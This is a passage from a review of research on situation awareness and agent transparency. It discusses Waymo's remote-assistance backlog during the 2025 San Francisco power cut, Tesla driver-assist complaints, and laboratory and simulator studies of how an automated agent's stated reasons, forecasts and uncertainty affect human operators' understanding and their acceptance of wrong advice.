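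Flach's charge of circularity is weaker here than in most accidents, because the evidence of what the pilots believed comes from their interviews and from recordings of what they said during the descent, such as "on glide path". Interviews after a crash are imperfect evidence, since memory adapts to the known result. None of the three pilots could remember where the thrust levers had been.

Hindsight also makes the choices look simpler than they were. Crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to landing, according to industry statistics cited in the official report and quoted by Lacagnina, but continuing below 500 feet with the engines at idle will seem reckless to anyone who knows about the seawall. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how the search for causes commonly stops at the people closest to the failure, though the NTSB looked well beyond them in this case. Still, one accident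 has no comparison group. The instructor who had met the exception several times evidently dealt with it each time, and nobody knows how many other pilots did so without reporting it.

### Cars that need a supervisor

Car drivers now face the same problem with far less training than airline captains. In *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017), Endsley described six months of driving her own Tesla Model S, whose Autopilot could steer and keep its distance on some roads. She had trouble keeping track of its modes, and the car sometimes did things she did not expect. Tesla also changed the software from time to time, so what she had learned could go out of date.

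The study is useful as a record of problems that drivers might encounter. Its only participant was a specialist in SA who knew what to look for, and it did not include a period with a different display for comparison. Most of the details are also out of date, since Tesla has replaced the software many times.

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a later system that also handles junctions but requires the driver to watch and take over. In complaints, some owners alleged that their cars had gone through red lights or displayed the wrong traffic-light colour on the screen. Others said that the car approached red lights without warning them what it was about to do.

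The two complaints about the display concern different problems. A wrong colour on the screen is a Level 1 error, but showing it may help the driver. If the light ahead is red and the screen shows green, the driver can see that the car has misread it and may have time to brake. If the car shows the light correctly but drives on anyway, the display gives no such warning, so the driver needs to know what the car plans to do. Complaints do not establish how often either problem occurs, or whether a different display would have prevented a crash. Drivers who noticed the mismatch and braked in time probably had less reason to write to the regulator.

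### Robotaxis that ask for help

A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so its supervisor works remotely and communicates with it through messages. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities, employs a "fleet response" team for this. When the driving software cannot resolve a situation with enough confidence, it sends the team a question. According to an earlier company post cited in TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, the staff then see live and recorded pictures from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional map of what its sensors detect.

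Waymo's 2024 description compares the help its staff give its cars to phoning a friend. The staff might indicate that a lane is closed or propose a path round an obstruction, but they do not steer. The software stays in control of the car and treats the answer as one more piece of information, which it checks against what it detects. This is one of the few two-way channels in everyday use. The car sends its view of the scene and its uncertainty, and the person sends back an interpretation or a plan.

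On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, gives the company's account. Its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that this is the safe choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but sent what the company calls a "concentrated spike" of requests. A backlog formed, some answers came late, and cars waiting for them added to the congestion.

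Waymo's post does not give the size of the team or the number of requests, but an example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 people are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can answer 40 questions a minute. At 30 questions a minute, the team keeps up. If a power cut doubles the rate to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait five minutes. On an ordinary day, the cars' difficulties are mostly unrelated, so quiet periods make up for busy ones, but the power cut caused difficulties for many cars at once.

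The delays also affected emergency services. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reported from a later hearing that at least three Waymo cars had hindered them, including one that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The surge of requests from the cars also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for police and firefighters, so anyone calling to report a blocked street had to wait longer.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wanted regulation of how companies use remote assistance. The way the questions were organised may also have been at fault. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law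 and technology centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who deal with each car separately may not see that one has to move before the rest can.

Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross unlit junctions "more decisively". In SA terms, each car had perceived the unlit signal correctly but lacked the wider explanation, which a person could have supplied once for the whole fleet. By telling the cars "the power is out in these districts", a person can answer thousands of their questions in advance, rather than answering them one at a time with "yes, go". The drone's operator gains the same advantage when she tells it to ignore a rule and adds the reason.

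The change also removes some human checks. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days, and they may have caught mistakes as well as causing delays. Its post does not include how often a person's answer changed what a car did, or how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a request. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether most of the requests were unnecessary. The next large power cut will allow a rough comparison if Waymo reports unsafe crossings as well as delays.

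## Laboratory experiments that add one level of information at a time

In a laboratory, researchers can give several groups of people the same task and change only what the agent tells them. Investigators of an accident such as Asiana flight 214 can work out what the crew misunderstood, but they cannot repeat the approach with a different display.

An early experiment suggested that comprehension (Level 2 SA) most needs help. Endsley and Kiris (1995) found that an intermediate level of automation was only partly effective at keeping people in the loop. According to *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), it raised Level 1 SA but not Level 2, apparently because people became more passive. If so, an agent that gives its reasons should help by supplying some of the comprehension that people no longer build up themselves. Most experiments that test this idea use the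 SAT model and add its levels in order.

### What people understood about the agent

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students watch the US Army's simulated squad robot follow a route and answer questions about it. One group saw only the robot's current status. Another also saw which areas would help or hinder the robot, and the last group saw these plus its projected status and the uncertainty. The researchers expected SA to rise with each addition, but found no significant difference between the groups. (Their abstract nonetheless concludes that such displays have the potential to improve SA.)

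Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) did find a difference with a later version of the robot. Their participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each of them used four displays:

- SAT 1 showed the robot's location, goal and resources, and what it had detected around it.
- SAT 1+2 added the main priority behind its actions, such as saving time.
- SAT 1+2+3 added forecasts, such as its arrival time and use of resources.
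- SAT 1+2+3+U added marks for uncertain information.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that people predicted the robot's future state better with the forecasts than with either display that showed less information. The forecasts also improved their comprehension of the robot's reasoning, but not their perception. Adding the uncertainty marks brought no further gain. Participants reported no extra workload.

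The two experiments' results may differ because of their designs. Boyce and colleagues compared separate groups of about 15 people, and in groups that small, ordinary differences in ability can hide the effect of a display. Selkowitz and colleagues compared each person with themselves, which removes most of that variation.

Part of the gain in projection may also show only that participants read and remembered the forecast. If the screen shows that the robot will arrive in 12 minutes and the researcher then asks when it will arrive, a participant can answer correctly by repeating the number. The gain in comprehension is more interesting because a forecast does not include the reason for an action.

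Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, came closer than the Army researchers to testing whether status alone is enough. In their first study, 48 participants watched a person and a software robot build a house together in the game Minecraft. Each participant saw three episodes of about ten minutes, which stopped every two minutes for SAGAT questions. In one episode, participants could see the robot's view of the game, which showed roughly where it was, what it carried and what it was doing. They saw nothing about how it chose its actions. In another, they also saw a short phrase stating what the robot's program had decided. In the remaining episode, they saw the program's rules as a decision tree, a branching diagram of the conditions it checked, with the current path highlighted.

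Explanations did not improve perception. Both the phrase and the tree improved comprehension, but only the tree improved people's ability to predict the robot's behaviour. This supports Endsley's claim about status, since people without an explanation could see what the robot was doing but understood and predicted it less well.

However, the phrase improved comprehension even though it contained only the program's current decision, without reasons. A person who knows what an agent has decided can evidently work out some of the rest.

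### Whether better understanding led to better work

In a second study, Paleja and colleagues had 30 other people build the house with the robot, and measured how long each team took with each kind of explanation. The robot could fetch materials and make parts, but only the person could build. All the participants had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

Paleja and colleagues divided the players by how fast they had built a house on their own. The 13 slower players, called novices, finished sooner with the phrase than with no explanation. The tree, which had improved SA the most in the first study, did not help them finish sooner. The 17 faster players, called experts, took longer with explanations than without. The researchers suggest that the experts already had a good enough idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading the explanations took more time than it saved.

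This should make designers cautious about treating SA scores as the goal. However, the researchers split participants into novices and experts after noticing two clusters in the data, and the resulting groups were small. A repeat that sets the dividing line in advance would be much stronger evidence. Different people answered the SA questions and built the house, so the two studies cannot show whether those who understood the robot best also worked best with it.

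Both novices and experts rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, but these ratings did not match the players' results.

Results on decisions were more encouraging in IMPACT, the project on directing several unmanned vehicles. A simulated agent proposed plans, and students chose which to carry out. Mercado and colleagues (2016) compared SAT 1, SAT 1+2 and SAT 1+2+3, the last of which included uncertainty. With the fullest display, students made the best decisions and their trust was best calibrated, meaning that they tended to accept the agent's correct recommendations and reject its incorrect ones. They took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

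Because the fullest display added forecasts and uncertainty together, either could have produced its advantage over SAT 1+2. Stowers and colleagues therefore separated them by comparing SAT 1+2, SAT 1+2+3 and SAT 1+2+3+U. Performance was again best with SAT 1+2+3+U, and workload again did not rise, but this time students responded more slowly as the information increased.

The slower responses may have come from the layout. Stowers and colleagues had moved most of the agent's information from the map to a separate area below it, with text and a sliding scale, so students had to look in two places. Their result also differs from that of the squad robot study, where marking uncertainty did not improve SA. Uncertainty about a forecast can change which of two plans is better, but it may matter less to someone who is only monitoring a robot.

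*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that people decided faster with more information. In this experiment, 131 undergraduates had at most 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to consider travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and how much each factor counted. Weather and other conditions could change the figures. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

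For half the missions, the program showed only its importance rating for each factor. For the other half, it also showed which conditions it had taken into account and their predicted effects on each plan. Students used the advice more accurately and reported a lower workload with the fuller display.

The fuller display probably saved time because students did not have to find the relevant conditions on the map and adjust the figures themselves. Chen and colleagues had expected this kind of saving. The display would probably save less time for someone who has nothing to calculate.

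### Accepting wrong advice

Wright and colleagues ran experiments on RoboLeader, a simulated agent that helps one person direct several robots, and reported the trials with wrong advice separately.

Sixty people each guided a convoy through a simulated town. When the map showed a possible hazard on the route, RoboLeader recommended a detour. A commander sent separate messages reporting whether the hazard was real or had cleared, so participants could judge the advice for themselves. Twelve of RoboLeader's 18 recommendations over three missions were right. Participants also watched the vehicles' cameras for threats and answered questions about the situation during the missions.

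Each of three groups of 20 received a different kind of message. The shortest only recommended a change of route. The next gave a reason, such as "due to Potential IED" (a possible roadside bomb). The longest gave the same reason and the number of hours since the report had arrived. Converting the group averages into percentages gives:

| Message | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
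| Recommendation only | 93% | 54% |
| With the reason | 91% | 19% |
| With the reason and its age | 94% | 44% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations that came without a reason, but fewer than a fifth of those that came with one. They still accepted nearly all of the right recommendations that came with a reason. The reasons therefore helped them tell good advice from bad, since mere suspicion would have led them to reject more of both. Naming the hazard may have helped people know what to look for in the commander's messages.

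Individuals varied widely around these averages. Eight people accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of those eight were in the group that received no reasons. Seventeen people accepted none, and 15 of them had received reasons.

Adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think that the age was ambiguous, and that people who were unsure how to interpret it deferred to the agent. The age is status information, and people cannot tell from "4 hours" alone whether the report is still reliable. If so, the result supports Endsley's argument that facts need an interpretation, rather than showing that people were told too much. A message such as "4 hours old, may have cleared" would test this, but no group received one.

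Receiving the reason did not overload people either. They found about 45 threats on the cameras whichever message they received, and those given the reason alone raised fewer false alarms than those given only the recommendation (16 against 21). Workload and decision time also did not differ significantly. However, the simulation paused while people decided, so the experiment provides little evidence about reading reasons against a deadline.

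Two of the other measures are reasons for caution about relying on questionnaires. The group that received only the reason made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings. The reason also did not significantly improve answers to the comprehension questions, although SAT 2 is supposed to support comprehension. Either the questions did not measure what people had learned, or the groups were too small to show it.

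In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also marked the hazards on the alternative route. The reasons then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because the more detailed map already gave people more grounds for judging the advice. Among those who received reasons, people who rated themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others.

Other studies have found that transparency can make people more likely to agree with an agent. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reviews two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues that used a similar vehicle task. In these experiments, a fuller display helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice but also made them more likely to agree. People improved mostly by accepting more of the correct advice, and to a lesser extent by rejecting more of the incorrect advice. In a study by Bhaskara and colleagues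 (2021), people with more information rejected less of the incorrect advice. An agent's reasons may reassure people who do not check them.

In the 2024 experiment, half the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, a simple warning that might have prompted such checks. When the program was less confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the warning had no overall benefit. It did not help them see which recommendations were wrong or lead them to make better use of the reasons on the screen.

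Another approach is to give people the facts before they see any advice. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) had 90 people decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms and the probe's angle of entry, while others went straight to charts of the proposed landing. Everyone made an initial decision, saw the computer's, and then made a final one.

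People who had seen the conditions agreed with the computer from the start in about 80 to 95% of cases. The others initially agreed in about 60 to 85% of cases, and changed their minds more often after seeing its answer. By the final decision, agreement was about 90% whatever people had seen.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the background information reduced over-reliance on the computer. Their experiment cannot show this because the computer was always right, so people who switched to its answer were correct to do so. Copying its every answer would have given a perfect score, whereas accepting everything from RoboLeader would have given 12 correct decisions out of 18. The results do show that people reached the right answer by themselves more often when they knew the conditions. That could protect them when the computer is wrong, but testing this would require an experiment in which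 the computer sometimes makes mistakes.

### Why adding levels in order hides their effects

Nearly all of these displays are cumulative, each adding information to the one before, so the display with forecasts also gives reasons and contains the most information. If people do best with it, the benefit may come from the forecasts, the amount of information, or the combination of forecasts and reasons.

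Suppose that an experiment with the drone counts how many of 100 decisions the operators get right. The numbers below are invented. In both cases a cumulative experiment would give the same three results, and only the display that it leaves out would tell the cases apart:

| Display | Case A | Case B | In a cumulative experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| Plan and reasons | 74 | 74 | Yes |
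| Plan, reasons and forecast | 84 | 84 | Yes |
| Plan and forecast | 82 | 70 | No |

In case A, the forecast produces almost all of the gain, and the designer could drop the reasons to save the operator time. In case B, the forecast is useless without the reasons, perhaps because operators do not believe it, so dropping them would lose the whole gain. Chen and colleagues' suggestion that hurried operators may need only SAT 1 and SAT 3 is therefore a good idea only in case A, and neither the Army's experiments nor the 2024 study shows which case is closer to the truth.

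The RoboLeader experiment has the same gap. No group received the age of the report without the reason, so the results do not show whether the age was harmful by itself or only in combination with the reason.

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) avoided the problem by showing each level separately. The 180 participants, in six groups of 30, defended cities from missiles in an online game. Some missiles would miss the cities and were not worth shooting at. Each group saw one of six extra graphics, two for each level of SA, and played both with and without an agent that did the aiming for them and was right 80% of the time.

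The graphics meant to support projection brought no clear improvement. When people aimed for themselves, lines showing the order in which the agent would attack the missiles reduced the share of threatening missiles they hit by 9 percentage points compared with playing unaided. Numbers giving each missile's priority (Level 1) and lines showing where each missile was heading (Level 2) worked best for avoiding harmless missiles. Either one raised the share of hits that were on real threats by 5 points.

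These labels do not match Endsley's levels well. The researchers counted a line showing where a missile will land as Level 2, but it is a projection. One of their Level 3 graphics was a chart of how well the team was scoring, with a mark for whether it was improving. It did not show what any missile would do. The results are therefore poor evidence against forecasts, and one of the best displays arguably was a forecast. Each level also had only two graphics, so one weak drawing could make the whole level look useless. SA did not differ significantly between the graphics, but the researchers measured it with a short form of SART, a self-rating.

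Daronnat and colleagues also compared descriptive graphics, which inform a person's own decision, with prescriptive ones, which steer them towards a particular choice. They counted the priority numbers and missile paths as descriptive and the agent's attack plan as prescriptive, and concluded that people did better with descriptive graphics. The abstract and conclusion both report this result, although one sentence in the discussion states the opposite. The result fits the evidence that people judge advice better when they have the means to form their own view. The two types are hard to separate, though, because a priority number is also a recommendation about which missile to hit first.

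### An experiment that would separate the levels

The simplest remedy is to test all four displays in the table. A quarter of the operators would see only the drone's plan, a quarter would see the plan with reasons, a quarter would see the plan with a forecast, and a quarter would see all three. Researchers could then measure the effect of the forecast with and without reasons.

This would still not control for the amount of information, since a display with a forecast has more on it than one without. A fifth group could have the plan and, in place of the forecast, an equal number of extra status figures, such as earlier battery readings and the drone's speed. These figures would have to be useful, because irrelevant ones would only distract the operators. Since two battery readings can reveal a headwind, this group would also test Endsley's claim directly. If it did as well as the group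 with the forecast, status information would have been enough, at least for people with time to do the arithmetic. Repeating the test with ten drones for each operator would show whether that was still true under pressure.

The drone should sometimes make different kinds of mistakes. If its software mistakes a failing motor for a headwind, the reasons it gives might reveal the mistake when the forecast alone would not. If the software estimates the wind correctly but leaves a detour out of its calculation, an operator could catch the error by comparing the plan with the forecast.

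When each person uses every display, as in the experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, somebody who has seen the drone's reasons for half an hour will remember how it works after the reasons disappear, which would make the display without them look better than it is. Using a separate group for each display avoids this but requires many more participants. Wright and colleagues calculated that 60 people in three groups gave them an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect. Testing whether a forecast helps more with reasons than without them takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, because the researchers have to compare two differences, each measured on only half of the participants.

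### Students and scripted agents

Most of the participants were young and new to the task. Those in the first RoboLeader experiment were 21 on average and had about an hour and a half of training. The vehicle study used undergraduates, who earned course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. Daronnat and colleagues recruited people aged 34 or under online. Srivastava and colleagues included people up to age 65, but assumed they knew little or nothing about landing probes on Mars.

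Beginners have no mental model of the agent and few habits, so they probably have more to gain from an explanation than people who do the job every day. The slower building by Minecraft experts points the same way, although those players were experts in the game and not in working with the robot. Students also have little at stake. Wright and colleagues had to exclude three people who fell asleep, and Boyce and colleagues set up a camera in case any of theirs did. (Boredom is realistic enough for somebody supervising automation, but an operator whose mistake could kill people has a stronger reason to fight it.)

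The agents were also artificial, in that they made mistakes far more often than anybody would accept from a machine in service. RoboLeader gave one wrong recommendation in three, and the agent in the vehicle study gave one in four. Experimenters make errors this frequent so that participants encounter enough of them in a short session. If an agent erred once in 1,000 decisions, a participant would have to make about 6,000 decisions to encounter six errors, which would take nearly 17 hours at ten seconds per decision. But seeing an agent fail every few minutes constantly reminds people to check its advice. Without that reminder, an operator whose drone has been right for a month might not read the reasons it gives at all.

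RoboLeader's reasons were also simpler than those most software could produce. The researchers wrote each one in advance to go with a recommendation, so it was only a few words long and named a hazard that the participant could find on the map. When a program chooses a route by weighing thousands of measurements, there may be no such short reason for its choice, and a sentence about one measurement could leave out whatever determined the route.

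## Simulator experiments with professional operators

Reactor operators and ships' navigators already know their jobs, so they may learn less from an agent's explanations than students in a laboratory, who have to learn the job and the agent at the same time. Researchers have found gains in comprehension and projection with students, but only some experiments with professionals in nuclear control, shipping and aviation have shown these gains.

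### Nuclear crews and two kinds of automation

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which imitates a whole power plant. In the first two, they made visible the automation that acts on individual components:

- interlocks, which block an action until some condition holds
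- controllers, which keep a quantity such as a water level at a set value
- limitations and protections, which step in when a quantity nears or passes a limit
- automatic programs, which run a fixed sequence of actions.

Devices like these can mislead an operator who sees only their status. For example, if she presses a pump's start button while a valve is closed, an interlock may keep the pump off. The display correctly shows "pump off", but it would show the same for a broken pump. If it also shows the interlock and the closed valve, she knows what to do next. In both experiments, transparency appeared to improve the crews' performance.

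In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the plant's step-by-step operating procedures, and dedicated displays showed what it was doing. The earlier benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to work for component-level automation, and they warn designers against assuming that it works for agents.

This result is awkward for Endsley's argument, because software that takes over procedures is much closer to the agents she had in mind than an interlock is. But the experiments differed in more than one way. Crews in the third had handed over work they would otherwise have done themselves, which can cause the out-of-the-loop problem, and they had to consult separate displays to follow it. They also knew the procedures from their training, so a display of the agent's progress may have given them little information they could not predict. An interlock,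 by contrast, can stop a pump without any visible sign. Putting the agent's information beside the pumps and valves it operates could help test whether the separate displays were the problem.

### Navigators and a ship that avoids collisions

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) had more success in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* with an agent that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. They asked 34 navigators to interpret its output in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. They also varied how much the agent disclosed about its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data, using four levels of transparency.

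More transparency improved the navigators' SA without raising their mental workload. Complex traffic made SA worse, raised workload and slowed the navigators down at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on Level 2 SA (comprehension). Navigators who could see the agent's reasoning understood it well even in complex traffic.

Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical work. How much the delay matters depends on when the message arrives. Suppose reading the reasons takes an extra 20 seconds and two ships are closing at a combined 30 knots. If they are 3 nautical miles apart, they will meet in six minutes, and the navigator can easily spare the time. At half a nautical mile, they will meet in one minute,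 and reading the reasons would take a third of that time.

The displays may have worked partly because the researchers designed them around the navigators' work. According to the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding collisions. Five navigators then helped develop the displays in workshops.

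However, the navigators only had to interpret the system, not take control from it. Somebody who understands why a ship is turning may not notice that the turn is a mistake, or may not correct it in time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reasons improve professionals' comprehension, but it does not show whether reasons improve their actions.

### Army aviators and automation that takes over tasks

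When control passes back and forth, as Endsley expected, an agent also has to alert the person before it takes or returns a task. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested two features of these handovers at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The participants were 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours.

The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop computer. They turned off warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks. A program estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress. The program selected a task to automate when the estimate rose too high, and one to return to the aviator when the estimate fell too low.

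Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the program made the handover and the aviator could not reverse it. In the transparent conditions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the program would act, and gave the aviator some influence over the program's choices. In the opaque conditions, the aviators saw only the switches.

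Vogl and colleagues measured SA with SAGAT questions, scored from 0 to 1. Their average scores were:

| Panel | Handover | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Hidden | Voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Shown | Forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Shown | Voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that hiding the panel improved both comprehension and projection, and recommend opaque displays with voluntary handover as the default for Army aircraft. Their scores support the claim about comprehension, although the difference is small when handover is voluntary. But aviators scored about twice as high on projection with the panel as without it, and the highest projection score came from a visible panel with forced handover, the combination that Vogl and colleagues rank worst. A misprint in the table is unlikely,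 because their statistical analysis of what distinguished the two displays also links higher projection scores to the panel.

The workload results have a similar problem. Vogl and colleagues report, from a combined analysis of ten measures, that the panel raised workload. The aviators' own ratings after each session hardly differed, averaging between 60 and 62 out of 100 in all four conditions. Only two of the ten measures, how efficiently the aviators multitasked and how well they dealt with the warning lights, differed significantly between the displays when taken separately. The researchers reversed the signs of both so that a higher number would always mean more workload. Read by that rule, their table shows better multitasking with the panel (0.80 against 0.63) and slightly better monitoring (67 against 65). Someone may have misread the reversed signs, but confirming this would require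 the original data. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, this experiment is not a good reason to hide an agent's state from pilots.

The evidence for voluntary handover is stronger. Aviators who decided for themselves whether to hand over tasks scored 0.84 on comprehension, against 0.64 for those whose tasks were reassigned automatically. But one comprehension question asked which tasks the program had automated during the last round, and people remember a change better if they made it themselves. The higher score may therefore reflect the aviators' memory of their own actions rather than a deeper understanding of the automation. These aviators also scored lower on perception (0.56 against 0.64), perhaps because deciding about each suggestion took attention from the tasks.

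The sample projection question has even less to do with flying. It asked how many seconds remained until the computer's next request for a workload rating. A pilot could answer that without understanding where the aircraft will be in a minute.

The aviators' answers to the trust questionnaires did not differ significantly between conditions. When Vogl and colleagues combined the questionnaires with measures of behaviour, they found an effect of handover but not of transparency. The clearest single difference was that aviators spent less time watching the automated fuel task when handover was voluntary. The researchers interpret this as better-calibrated trust. It could equally be complacency, since they had designed the automation to achieve only about 80% on that task, so it was sensible to check the tanks occasionally.

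### Airline pilots who saw a bad route

In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) tested 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground, in flight-planning experiments. Some participants chose a poor route that a computer had recommended. The researchers concluded that a computer's early suggestion affects how people assess the situation, as well as which solution they prefer.

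Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, recruited airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot replanned four flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a program. In the simplest version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer calculated the fuel and time. In the second, the pilot could also ask for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. The third did all this and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

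Ten pilots used each version. The first three flights gave these results:

| What pilots did | Drew routes only | Could ask for a route | Saw a route at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: took the computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight 2: missed the faster way round | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Flight 3: took the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

(Those who only drew routes did not see the computer's suggestion. The table counts those who arrived at the same one.)

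The third flight was designed to test whether pilots would accept a bad route. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed a path between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. Any airline pilot would know that storm forecasts can be wrong, but some of those who were shown the route from the start still accepted it.

Nine of the ten pilots in that group examined an alternative in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so they had not simply obeyed the computer. Several worked out a western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near its end. They then went back to the computer's eastern route without considering what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

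The first flight helps to explain why. Pilots who drew their own route had to build it one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where it passed the storm. There they could see how little room it left, and six of the ten chose a wider path. Most of the others looked at the computer's route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. (Both routes were reasonable in this case. The researchers admit that they had not foreseen the difference themselves, having paid too little attention to the uncertainty of the forecast.)

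Pilots who draw a route alone can also choose poor routes. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots without suggestions went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and added eight minutes. Three of them had never looked at the winds. On the third flight, one pilot went so far around the weather that he used 24% more fuel than the sensible route needed. Withholding the computer's plan therefore protects pilots from problems the plan doesn't account for, but it leads to more inefficient routes when the plan is good.

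### When the agent should send its recommendation

The flight-planning results suggest separating facts and forecasts from recommendations. The drone's software could report the headwind and the expected battery charge on landing as soon as it has calculated them, and ask the operator where to land before recommending a site.

A delay alone may achieve little, though. Drawing the route protected the pilots because it made them look closely at the weather beside it. An operator who only waits for the software's answer gains nothing from the delay. If the agent has to recommend something at once, its display could draw the operator's attention to the weakest part of the plan, for instance by opening the map where the route passes closest to a storm and showing how far the storm might move.

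The navigators took longer when they had reasons to read, which is another argument for reporting problems early. If only seconds remain, the agent has to leave out its reasons, and the operator is more vulnerable to a bad recommendation.

### What professionals already know

A professional can often reach Level 2 (comprehension) and Level 3 (projection) without help. Suppose an autonomous ship turns to starboard because another motor vessel is crossing from that side. Any qualified navigator knows that the collision regulations require the ship to keep clear, so the explanation "giving way to crossing vessel" might hardly help them, though it might help a student a good deal.

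The rule for weighing a message against the interruption it causes shows how the same message can help one person and hinder another. Suppose working out the reason for the turn takes a minute and reading it takes 5 seconds. If there is a 60% chance that a trainee does not know the reason, the message saves 36 seconds on average, for a net gain of 31 seconds. If the chance is only 5% for an experienced navigator, the message saves 3 seconds on average but takes 5 seconds to read.

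The navigator cannot know from experience what this particular system has detected or how it has interpreted it. It might have classified a trawler with its nets out as an ordinary motor vessel, to which different rules apply. If the system reports "Treating the vessel ahead as a motor vessel", she learns something new and can check it by looking out of the window. The reasons a system gives professionals should therefore concentrate on its inputs, its assumptions and where it departs from normal practice. This may also be why the nuclear crews benefited from seeing interlocks, whose effects were otherwise hidden, but not from displays about procedures they already knew.

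However, expertise is not a reliable safeguard. The airline pilots knew far more about thunderstorms than was built into the program, but they used that knowledge mainly when something on the screen prompted them to. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. All 30 were airline pilots, so this result doesn't show how beginners would have compared.

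None of these experiments tested both novices and professionals with the same displays, so the idea that experts gain less from explanations remains an inference. The Minecraft study, in which explanations slowed the better players, is the closest to a direct test.

### Small samples and realistic simulators

Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, so these experiments are small. In the flight-planning study, four of the ten pilots who saw the bad route at once chose it, compared with one of the ten who drew their own route. If the software made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 15% of the time. The researchers would have needed roughly 30 pilots for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

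Small samples are a particular problem in experiments with nuclear operators, because they work in crews and each crew's performance counts as one result. Thirty operators in crews of three would provide only ten results. When such an experiment finds no benefit from a display, as Skraaning and Jamieson's third did, the display may not have helped, or its effect may have been too small to detect with so few crews.

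The realism that these studies gain in return varies a lot:

| Study | What was realistic | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson | Licensed crews, whole-plant simulator | Real danger |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | Navigators, displays built around their job | Having to act on what they understood |
| Vogl and colleagues | Qualified aviators, several tasks at once | An aircraft to fly, in a simulator or otherwise |
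| Layton and colleagues | Airline pilots, weather based on real data | A cockpit, a crew and other duties |

The Army experiment benefits the least from using professional operators. Its aviators were experienced at flying helicopters and aeroplanes, but they had to learn the desktop tasks that day and needed only 60% on each to pass the training. Their flying experience gave them no mental model of the program that took tasks away from them. In that respect they resembled the students in the laboratory, and their results are weak evidence of what an expert would gain.

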